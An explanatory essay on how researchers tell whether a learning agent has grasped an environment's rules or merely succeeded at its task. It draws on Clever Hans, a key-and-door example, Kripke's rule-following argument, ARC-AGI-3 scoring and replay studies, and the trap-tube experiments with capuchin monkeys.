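# Telling whether a learning agent has understood an environment's rules or only succeeded at its task

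## Winning a task and knowing its rules

Artificial agents learn to play games, steer robots and do office work largely by acting and seeing what happens. An agent that succeeds at a task may have learned the rules of its environment, or it may have found something that only happens to work there, such as a memorised sequence of moves or a mistaken theory that has not yet met a case where it fails. Performance on the task doesn't distinguish these possibilities. When conditions change, an agent that knows the rules can apply them to new situations, but one that doesn't may fail without any warning in its earlier scores.

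Researchers have several ways to tell whether an agent has learned an environment's rules or only succeeded at its task. They read records of its play, change the environment after the agent has learned it, give the agent the rules it is missing, ask it questions, check whether its predictions are consistent with one another, inspect its network, and examine the rules it states. These methods all rely on a few definitions and some simple reasoning about evidence.

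### Agents, environments and rules

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the *agent*, and everything outside it the *environment*. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's *state* and selects an *action*. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The agent may be a neural network whose connections change during training, or a language model that keeps notes on what it has tried. Either counts as a learning agent if its behaviour can change with experience.

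Where the numbers of states, actions and rewards are finite, one function describes everything the environment does:

p(s′, r | s, a)

The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. It combines two rules that an agent can learn separately. The *transition rule* determines what state follows from a given state and action. Summing p over all possible rewards gives this rule: p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵣ p(s′, r | s, a). The *goal rule* determines which outcomes count as success, which the rewards encode. In chess, the way a knight moves is part of the transition rule, and winning by checkmate is part of the goal rule. A player could know every legal move and still believe that the aim is to capture the most pieces.

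A *policy* is, roughly, a mapping from the states an agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. Datawhale's *Introduction to RL*, which restates Sutton and Barto's definitions, adds that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. So an agent can win with only a policy, without holding the function p or any approximation to it. Trial and error can produce a good policy by strengthening whatever actions came before a reward, without any general account of why they worked.

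*Task success* means reaching the scored outcome, however the agent reached it. *Rule understanding* means having information about the rules that the agent can use to predict, plan and adapt in situations it was not trained or scored on. Understanding comes in degrees, and it does not guarantee success. Sutton and Barto say that an agent may know everything about how its environment works and still face a difficult learning task, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

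### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists made a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines *competence* as a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and *performance* as what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, which doesn't show that the speaker cannot conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so poor motor control may explain the dropped toys.

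An agent can succeed at a task without knowing its rules, or know the rules and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the opposite example of a model that fails because it cannot answer in the format a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence. Beger, Yi and colleagues, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), found that accuracy overstated models' grasp of puzzles presented as text and understated it when the same puzzles were presented as images.

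Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, is the best-known case of success without the supposed competence. He tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed able to read, count and add. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody could. For sums, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated each sum immediately, this time knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

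Pfungst then looked for the source of the help. With large blinders on, Hans was right 6% of the time when he certainly could not see the questioner and 89% of the time when he could. He was responding to small involuntary movements. Questioners bent forward after setting a problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads upward when the taps reached the right number, which stopped it. Hans had learned to follow these movements, and they led him to the right answer whenever he could clearly see a questioner who knew it. A *shortcut* is a pattern like this, which is not the rule but produces correct actions in the situations where the agent learned, and which fails in situations where the rule requires a different action.

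Two details of the investigation matter for anyone testing a machine. The tests in which nobody knew the answer refuted the claim that Hans could read before Pfungst had any idea what Hans was using instead. A sloppy control nearly made the claim seem credible. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders that the horse could perhaps peer over, which left a third of the tests with blinders undecided. Hans answered 72% of the undecided ones correctly, so von Osten could count them as tests in which the horse could not see and conclude that Hans needed no visual signs.

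Harding and Sharadin build this lesson into their definition of a capability in machine learning, which *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises. A model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and if its success is not a coincidence. Hans was reliable on exhibition days, but his taps were connected to arithmetic only through someone who had done the sum.

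### The key-and-door game

A small invented game illustrates the problem. A room holds a red key, a blue key and a door with a coloured frame. Only the key that matches the frame's colour opens the door. The agent moves one square at a time, can carry one key, and gets one try at the door. Researchers use similar environments. For instance, the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) run in MiniGrid, an open-source package of grid worlds in which a key can unlock a door of the same colour.

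There is a single practice level. Its frame is red, and the red key lies nearer to the agent's starting square than the blue one. Four agents have learned on it:

- Agent A replays a fixed list of moves.
- Agent B takes the nearer key.
- Agent C takes the red key.
- Agent D takes the key that matches the frame.

B, C and D can also find their way to a key and then to the door, wherever these are. All four agents win the practice level every time. Their results on other levels depend on what the evaluator changes.

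| Level | A: fixed moves | B: nearer key | C: red key | D: matching key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice level | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| Door moved a few squares | fails | wins | wins | wins |
| Keys swapped, so blue is nearer | fails | fails | wins | wins |
| Frame repainted blue | fails | fails | fails | wins |
| Keys swapped and frame repainted blue | wins | wins | fails | wins |

Moving the door makes only A fail, because its list of moves now ends at a blank wall. Swapping the keys makes both A and B fail. B takes the nearer key, which is now the wrong one, and A walks to the old spot and picks up the same blue key. Repainting the frame makes every agent except D fail.

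In the last level, A and B win again because the frame is also blue and swapping the keys puts the blue key where A's moves lead and where B goes first. An evaluator who changed as much as possible to make the test harder would therefore catch C but miss A and B. Repainting only the frame would be a much better test, even though it changes less.

D has limits that none of these levels reveals. If the designer rewired the door so that only the non-matching key opened it, D would fail its first attempt. We would then want to know how much evidence it needed before switching keys. An agent that switched after one failure would fit the definition of rule understanding better than one that kept trying matching keys.

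### How much a win counts as evidence

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The standard measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither explanation.

Each of the four agents wins the practice level with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 after any number of wins. A thousand wins would be strong evidence that an agent wasn't wandering at random, but wouldn't help tell A, B, C and D apart.

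New levels can provide better evidence. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the agent guesses which key to take. A guesser wins half of the new levels and D wins all of them, so one win favours D by 2 to 1. The ratios of independent results multiply, so five wins favour D by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The evaluator then multiplies their starting odds by 32. If they first thought a guesser ten times as likely as D, they should now think D about three times as likely as a guesser.

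Independence matters here because if the agent makes the same guess every time it sees a given level, replaying that level adds no evidence. In five plays of one new level, the first gives 2 to 1 evidence and the other four add nothing.

The same calculation applies to C when the frame's colour varies at random. C wins exactly when the frame is red, so its chance of winning five levels in a row is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. But the evaluator can see which colours came up. A single win on a blue frame rules C out, because C cannot win there, whereas five wins on red frames are no evidence against it. It is usually better to work out in advance where the candidate explanations disagree, and test those cases, than to vary things at random.

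The same arithmetic applies to losses. If D never slipped, one loss would eliminate it, but real agents do slip. Suppose an agent that has the matching rule still wins only 95% of new levels. Each win then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and five wins bring them to about 25 to 1. Each loss multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, so four wins and a loss leave them at about 1.3 to 1, little changed from before the test. How far a failure counts against understanding therefore depends on how often an agent that did understand would fail anyway. An evaluator who ignores step limits, blurred images or awkward answer formats will misjudge that rate.

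The same reasoning applies to Pfungst's card tests. A horse that could read and a horse that watched the questioner would both tap correctly when the questioner knew the number, so the horse's 98% accuracy in those tests fits both explanations. Only the 49 tests in which the questioner did not know the number could distinguish them.

In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a language model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one of the games, LS20, a goal admits the player only when a key matches it in shape, colour and orientation, and stepping on a tile marked with a plus turns the key. The model noticed the flash that signals a match, but took it to mean that it had collected the plus, and set off for the goal. Its mistaken account and the true rule both predicted that the goal would open, so reaching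 the goal could not show which was correct. The model corrected itself some replies later.

In 9 of 18 recorded human trajectories, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. In the session that Aioanei and colleagues describe in detail, this undid the match and gave the player another look at what the tile does. They note that the recordings don't establish why players did this, but the extra step produced an observation that walking to the goal could not. An agent that keeps a wrong account of the rules can fail later. One described in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cleared one level on a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the next by relying on it.

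### Why no record of play settles the rule

Even a perfect score on every level in the table would not distinguish D from some other agents. Agent E, for example, takes the red key when the frame is red and the blue key in all other cases. E and D make the same choice on every level that contains only red and blue. They differ when a green key is added and the frame is green, because E still takes the blue key. Testing with green rules out E, but another agent could match red, blue and green correctly and still fail on yellow.

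The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1982, in a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who has never dealt with numbers above 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for everything else, so the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has done before fits both functions. The person's dispositions to answer do not settle which function they meant, because the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. Kripke argues that the greater simplicity of addition does not settle it either.

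Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. Training supplies a finite history of use, and a test on new examples, even unusual ones, only makes that history longer. They also report an example from addition, where all their models were close to perfect on numbers as long as those in their training but collapsed on longer ones. They argue that a model that had the rule but ran short of memory or precision should get worse gradually, so they read the sudden collapse as a sign that the rule was missing. That seems reasonable, though a hard limit on the positions a network can handle might also cause a sudden collapse.

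The same difficulty arises with ordinary classifiers, without any exotic functions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, but it conforms equally well to the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. Correct answers on ordinary pictures show that the network conforms to a rule, but not that it uses that rule.

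Evaluators can do their work without an answer to Kripke. His sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's mind and past behaviour and asks what fact could make "plus" mean addition. An evaluator needs to know only which of several mechanisms produced these wins and where it will stop producing them. For that purpose, only some rivals matter. A, B and C are live alternatives because practice on one level with a red frame and a nearby red key rewards each of them exactly as much as it rewards D. The policy "take the matching key until next Tuesday, then the other one" fits the record just as well, but nothing in the practice level would push an agent towards it. Setting it aside is a judgement about how agents learn, and that judgement could be wrong.

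Experimenters can also overlook rival explanations. Von Osten was convinced that his horse Hans could hear a question that the questioner only spoke inwardly, and he designed his tests around the animal's hearing. The best protection is a test that controls for a whole group of explanations at once. Hiding the answer from everyone present controlled for any explanation that depended on the questioner, whether through sight, sound or something nobody had thought of.

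Kripke's reply to the sceptic appeals to a community whose members keep correcting one another's use of a word. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test has no such community, only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. Evaluators can make up part of the difference by adding levels whenever they think of another rule the agent might be following, and by claiming no more than those levels support. A modest number of well-chosen levels can support or refute a bounded claim such as "This agent picks the matching key wherever the keys lie, for red and blue frames". Whether the agent would also match a colour it has never seen is a separate claim that needs its own test, such as a level with a green door.

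## What scores, action counts and replays show

When an agent wins, the first thing to rule out is luck. Suppose a level offers five actions at every step, and exactly one sequence of six actions solves it. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of that length. A player who picks actions at random and restarts after every sixth one has a 1 in 15,625 chance on each try. The chance of at least one win in n independent tries is

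1 − (1 − 1/15,625)ⁿ

which comes to about 6% for 1,000 tries and 72% for 20,000. An agent that clears this level after 20,000 tries may know nothing about it except which buttons exist.

The *chance baseline*, meaning the success rate of a player who acts at random, depends heavily on details of the level. With five actions to choose from at each step, a six-step level has 15,625 possible sequences and an eight-step level has 390,625. If only one sequence wins the eight-step level, a random player has about a 5% chance of winning at least once in 20,000 tries. If 50 sequences win the six-step level, the chance is about 96% in only 1,000 tries. An evaluator who doesn't know how many sequences win can estimate the baseline by running a random player on the level.

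A program that records the result of every action can do much better than random play without any general account of the rules. Suppose the level has only 40 distinct states, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. With five actions per state, there are 200 combinations, and the program needs to try each only once. It also needs extra moves to return to states with untried actions, but it will find the solution. By then it has a correct table of transitions for part of this level. The table has no entries for states the program never visited, so it doesn't help on the next level.

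Random play and exhaustive search both win eventually, but they usually take far more actions than a player who works out what the actions do. Evaluators therefore count actions as well as wins.

### The ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that includes the key-turning game LS20, scores players mainly on their action counts. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between turns. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

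The designers tested each game against random play before accepting it. They ran random players for up to a million steps and required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten. They also mapped the states a player can reach to calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. The limit was one win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels could be easier. A random player wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 attempts, so 1,000 attempts have a 94% chance of including a win.

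For each level an agent completes, the score compares a, the number of actions it took, with h, a human reference:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the reference is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Only actions that affect the game count. Reasoning and calls to other software are free. To save money, the foundation also stops an official run once the agent has spent five times the human median on a level, so under that rule a completed level cannot earn less than 4%. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's own text gives the maximum as 115%.)

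When the benchmark was released, the human reference was the second-best tester's action count. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this depended too much on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best action count unreachable however well the player did afterwards. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now defines the reference as the upper median action count of first-time players on each level. If four or five people complete a level, the reference is the third-lowest count.

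Each level's ranking includes only the players who completed it, so the "median human" is the median among those players. This can exclude most testers. In the game KA59, seven of ten testers cleared the first level and three cleared the last. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the reference on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and ten times as many on level 3, and never completes level 4. Assuming no early cut-off, its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.01) / 15, or about 10%. The two levels it didn't complete carry 60% of the weight. This weighting makes sense if early levels are the easiest to win without understanding, and the chance of 1 in 355 on the first level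 of LS20 supports that.

### Search in the 2025 preview

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a thirty-day competition on six preview games, three of them hidden from the entrants. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the results, with scores calculated from preliminary human data.

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | random search guided by a small network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
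| Blind Squirrel | random search guided by rules and a map of states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | search over a map of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | random search guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | random play plus a language model shown video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
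| Tomas Engine | language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The four entries that cleared the most levels were all forms of search. StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, used about 14,000 actions per level cleared. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it identified the objects that respond to clicking. This is knowledge of a small part of the transition rule, but it includes no information about the goal.

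Agents rank quite differently by levels cleared than by efficiency score. Tomas Engine cleared a single level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than Explore It Till You Solve It, which cleared twelve in 278,158. Neither ranking measures understanding directly, because an agent could clear one level quickly by luck, or clear twelve over many actions without understanding anything.

The program behind Explore It Till You Solve It works much like the patient searcher with the 200 combinations. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how it divides the screen into single-coloured patches and guesses from their size, shape and colour which ones a player could click. The program records each screen and the result of each action, then heads for the nearest screen that still has an untried action. It uses no training and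 no language model. In full eight-hour runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, more than in the official evaluation, where a bug sent it into loops.

The search program did worst where the number of states grew sharply, for example from the third level of LS20 onwards. That level adds colour to the key's properties, so the player can be in the same position with several different keys. The program treats each combination as a new state, which gives it a much larger table to fill. A player who had understood what the tiles do would have only one more thing to learn.

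Rudakov and colleagues also compared methods with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. On the three private games, random play solved 6 levels, and the best entry built on a language model, which used GPT-4.1 to write code, solved 5. The GPT-4.1 result comes from one run, so it doesn't show that the model was worse than chance. But a score that random play can match isn't evidence of understanding, however sensible the agent's explanations sound. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

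### Reading the replays

When the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%. Agents with scores that low can still differ widely in how much they understood. One might have noticed nothing, while another might have worked out most of the rules but missed the last one. ARC-AGI-3 records every action, often with the *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces before it chooses a move, so researchers can look for these differences.

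ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 such replays of public games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The researchers downloaded the logs, wrote out a correct strategy for each game, and asked two coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, to compare the models' reasoning with the strategy and look for failures. They then looked for patterns across games and across the two models, and a person checked the findings.

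In the most common failure, the agent correctly noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth step Opus knew that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen that another key poured the paint. It never connected the two, and it scored zero. In another game it discovered that it should rotate a piece and then place it, but it then tried to make the shapes overlap completely, which wasn't the goal. Opus had learned parts of the transition rule correctly but had the wrong goal rule.

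The models also mistook new games for old ones. They explained what they saw by analogy with Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many others, and then used their actions to test features the new game didn't have. GPT-5.5 took LS20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to smash bricks.

The third pattern ARC Prize describes bears most directly on whether a win shows understanding. Opus cleared level 1 of KA59 in 37 actions. It relied on a false hypothesis, that clicking teleported the active character, but the level was easy enough to clear anyway. Level 2 required pushing things and matching shapes. Opus turned its false hypothesis into a plan to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

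Opus's 37 actions on level 1 of KA59 were a decent result. ARC Prize gives the run a game score of 2.04%. The game has seven levels, so level 1 carries 1/28 of the weight, and Opus must have earned about 57% on it, which implies a human reference of about 28 actions. Three of the ten human testers never cleared the level. An evaluator who had only the level 1 score would have ranked Opus among the better players.

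In another game, AR25, Opus correctly recognised at its fourth step that its movements were mirrored, and it cleared level 1 with that understanding. Its game score was 0.15%. With eight levels, that implies a score of about 5% on level 1, or more than four times as many actions as the reference. The run with the wrong theory earned roughly ten times that level score. Both runs failed on level 2. In AR25, Opus discovered the new mechanic, a mirror axis that the player can move, but then invented further rules about punching holes and flipping things.

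ARC Prize chose these two runs out of 160 because they illustrate the point. They still show that an agent can have a low action count on a single level and a false account of the rules.

The study also found a difference between the models that their scores didn't show. Opus tended to settle on one theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and more often stated the right one, but failed to commit to it. In KA59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never built a plan around them. Opus therefore needs a reason to doubt its theory, while GPT-5.5 needs help using the information it already has.

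One reason to treat the study as exploratory is that GPT-5.5's explanations and its official score come from different runs. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the standard test, which produced the score, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to elicit fuller descriptions of what was happening in the game. Asking a model to explain a game may change how it plays.

Language models read the runs first, so a person checking their findings can reject false ones but won't see failures the models missed. ARC Prize doesn't report how often its checkers disagreed with the models, or how many of the 160 runs showed each pattern. The models also had the correct strategy, and nearly all the runs they read had failed, and it is easy to find the fatal mistake in a run that you know went wrong. Applying the same procedure to successful runs would be a good control, since it would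 show how often an agent wins while holding a false theory.

Finally, a trace may not reflect what produced the agent's moves, which is a problem for any test that relies on an agent's own account. KA59 is more convincing than most of the examples because Opus wrote that it should click on the targets and then clicked on them.

### Memory between moves

In July 2026 OpenAI offered a different explanation for some of these failures. To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor of GPT-5.5, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once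 the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

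This changes how the replay study can be interpreted. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as a model might well do if it had to interpret the game afresh before every move. Such a model could have worked out the rule several times and lost it each time. Forgetting doesn't explain the KA59 run well, though, because Opus carried its mistaken idea about clicking into level 2, where forgetting it would probably have helped.

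ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It had reason to be strict about harnesses. Before the launch, it had asked researchers to build general harnesses while showing them only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, up from 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that success on games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to new ones. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had seen, so the harness evidently helped with some unfamiliar games and not others.

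If a designer who has played the games writes hints into the harness, the agent's score partly reflects the designer's understanding. A harness that preserves the model's own reasoning gives it no information about the game beyond what it found out by playing. Preserving that reasoning therefore seems acceptable when testing whether an agent has learned the rules, provided that "the agent" means the model together with its memory. A person who could remember only brief notes from one move to the next would also look slow to learn.

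### Results at the end of 2026

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the *Standard harness* as one that carries forward notes the model selects, and the *Provider Adapter harness* as one that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter in September 2026. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

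ARC Prize doesn't specify in its summary which harness the 96% comes from. The figure must describe either the adapter runs or only the levels that Astra finished, because an agent that beat the median on 96% of all levels would score well above 62.7%. An agent that didn't beat the median on the other 4% could still score 99.9%, since it can earn up to 115% on one level and so make up for a slower one in the same game.

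When Astra reasoned more before each move, its score with the Standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, its score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". A plausible explanation is that Astra spent much of its effort in the standard runs reconstructing what it had already worked out. Greater effort also made the standard runs cheaper, because Astra finished games in fewer actions.

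GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the two settings separately for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The first row repeats ARC Prize's own figures for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
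|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest with the Standard harness, at 81.2%, so which model ranks first also depends on the harness. Comparing models across different harnesses is even less reliable. TNW points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness Astra scores 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise between models released two months apart.

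Entries to the foundation's annual competition must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models. The results came out on 4 December. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, an agent that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The best entries in 2025 searched for wins, but this agent uses short batches of actions to test ideas about a game's rules. It keeps files that outlast the model's working memory, where it saves the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful scripts. It gets no training on the test games.

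### How much an efficient score establishes

A score near 100% on unfamiliar games rules out blind search. If the human reference for the earlier level with a single six-step solution is 20 actions, a random player gets three full tries within that limit and has a 3 in 15,625 chance of solving it, or about 0.02%. Its chance of solving six such levels in a row, each within 20 actions, is around 5 in 10²³. Exhaustive search does better but still falls far short. The best version of Rudakov and colleagues' program solved 19 levels across six games when allowed 4,000 actions per game, while people typically clear a level in tens of actions.

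The score does not penalise reasoning, so an agent that has built a model of the game can try thousands of action sequences in that model and then play only the one that works. Such a search finds the right moves only if the model correctly predicts their effects, which is a large part of understanding the rules. ARC Prize reports that Astra did something similar, turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the state. Other agents write the rules as a program they can run.

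This argument depends on private games. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recordings of human players. Like agent A in the key-and-door game, it follows a fixed list of moves, and its action counts are excellent. The semi-private games protect against this unless they have leaked. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of a leak, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's servers.

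Practice on similar games is harder to exclude. The technical report argues that models had already practised in this way for the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, where a developer can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, used the correct code numbers for the colours in those puzzles without being told what they were. A model that had practised on similar interactive games might recognise a familiar mechanic immediately and play efficiently, though it would still need to identify which mechanics a particular game uses. Its score would be weaker evidence of how it would cope with a mechanic unlike anything in its training. The earlier models' habit of treating other games as Sokoban, which wasted so many actions, would look like rapid learning in a game that did work like Sokoban.

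The score also penalises some of the behaviour that best reveals understanding. In LS20, the players who turned the key again before entering the goal used extra actions but learned more about what the tile does. An agent that stopped experimenting once its theory was good enough to win would score higher than one that kept testing it. The models don't know how ARC Prize will score them, so they are probably not saving actions on purpose, but the scoring still biases how evaluators rank them.

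Even a score of 100% doesn't show how general an agent's rules are. Later levels test what the agent learned from earlier ones, which is how Opus's misunderstanding came to light in KA59. Clearing all seven levels of that game efficiently would therefore be much better evidence of understanding than clearing one. But a false belief that gets an agent through the last level is never tested again, and that level carries the most weight in the game score. In the key-and-door game, if every level had a red frame, an agent that always takes the red key would earn the same score and leave the same replays as one that matches the key to the frame, no matter how many levels they played.

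## Changing the environment after the agent has succeeded

In a *transfer test*, the evaluator changes the environment after the agent has learned, choosing a change that will produce different results for agents that succeeded in different ways. One example is repainting the door frame in the key-and-door game to catch an agent that always takes the red key.

Transfer tests can reveal shortcuts that repeated replays would not, but their results are easy to misread. An agent may fail a transfer test for reasons that have little to do with whether it knew the rules.

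### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example in the key-and-door game | What it exposes | What else could cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New appearance, same rules | Draw the keys and door in another style | Reliance on how things look | The agent can't recognise the objects |
| Removed cue | Swap the keys, so the nearer one is wrong | Reliance on that cue | The unfamiliar scene disrupts the agent in some other way |
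| Changed rule | Rewire the door to open only for the non-matching key | A habit that doesn't respond to new evidence | The agent has had no chance to learn the new rule |
| Easier version | Start the agent next to the matching key | Reliance on details of the harder version | The change also removed something the agent needed |

Changing the environment's appearance or removing a cue leaves its rules unchanged, so an agent that knows them already has the information it needs. If a rule changes, such as when a door is rewired to open with a different key, an agent that knew the old rule should do worse on its first try than one that guesses. How quickly the agent switches keys is therefore better evidence of understanding than its first result.

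An agent that fails a harder level may know the rules but lack the speed or foresight to use them. If the new version is instead easier than the original in every respect, a lack of speed or foresight can't explain a failure. But the evaluator has to show that the new version is easier for the agent as well as for people.

### The trap tube

Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about a transfer test called the *trap tube*, and their argument covers most of the ways such a test can mislead. The tube is transparent and horizontal, with a hole in the middle that leads to a small trap. The experimenter places a reward to one side of the hole and gives the animal a stick. If the animal pushes from the end farther from the reward, the reward comes out of the tube, but if it pushes from the nearer end, the reward falls into the trap.

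In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, published in 1994, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins that could already push a reward out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, got 95% of its last 60 trials right.

The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and couldn't catch anything. Rb went on avoiding it. Researchers interpreted this kind of result to mean that the animals had learned a rule about the look of the trap and nothing about how it worked (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011, *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*). Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that Rb followed an even simpler rule, putting the stick into whichever end was farther from the reward, which always works when the trap is in the middle.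 When they moved the trap off centre, so that this habit could push the reward into it, Rb solved only 20% of the trials.

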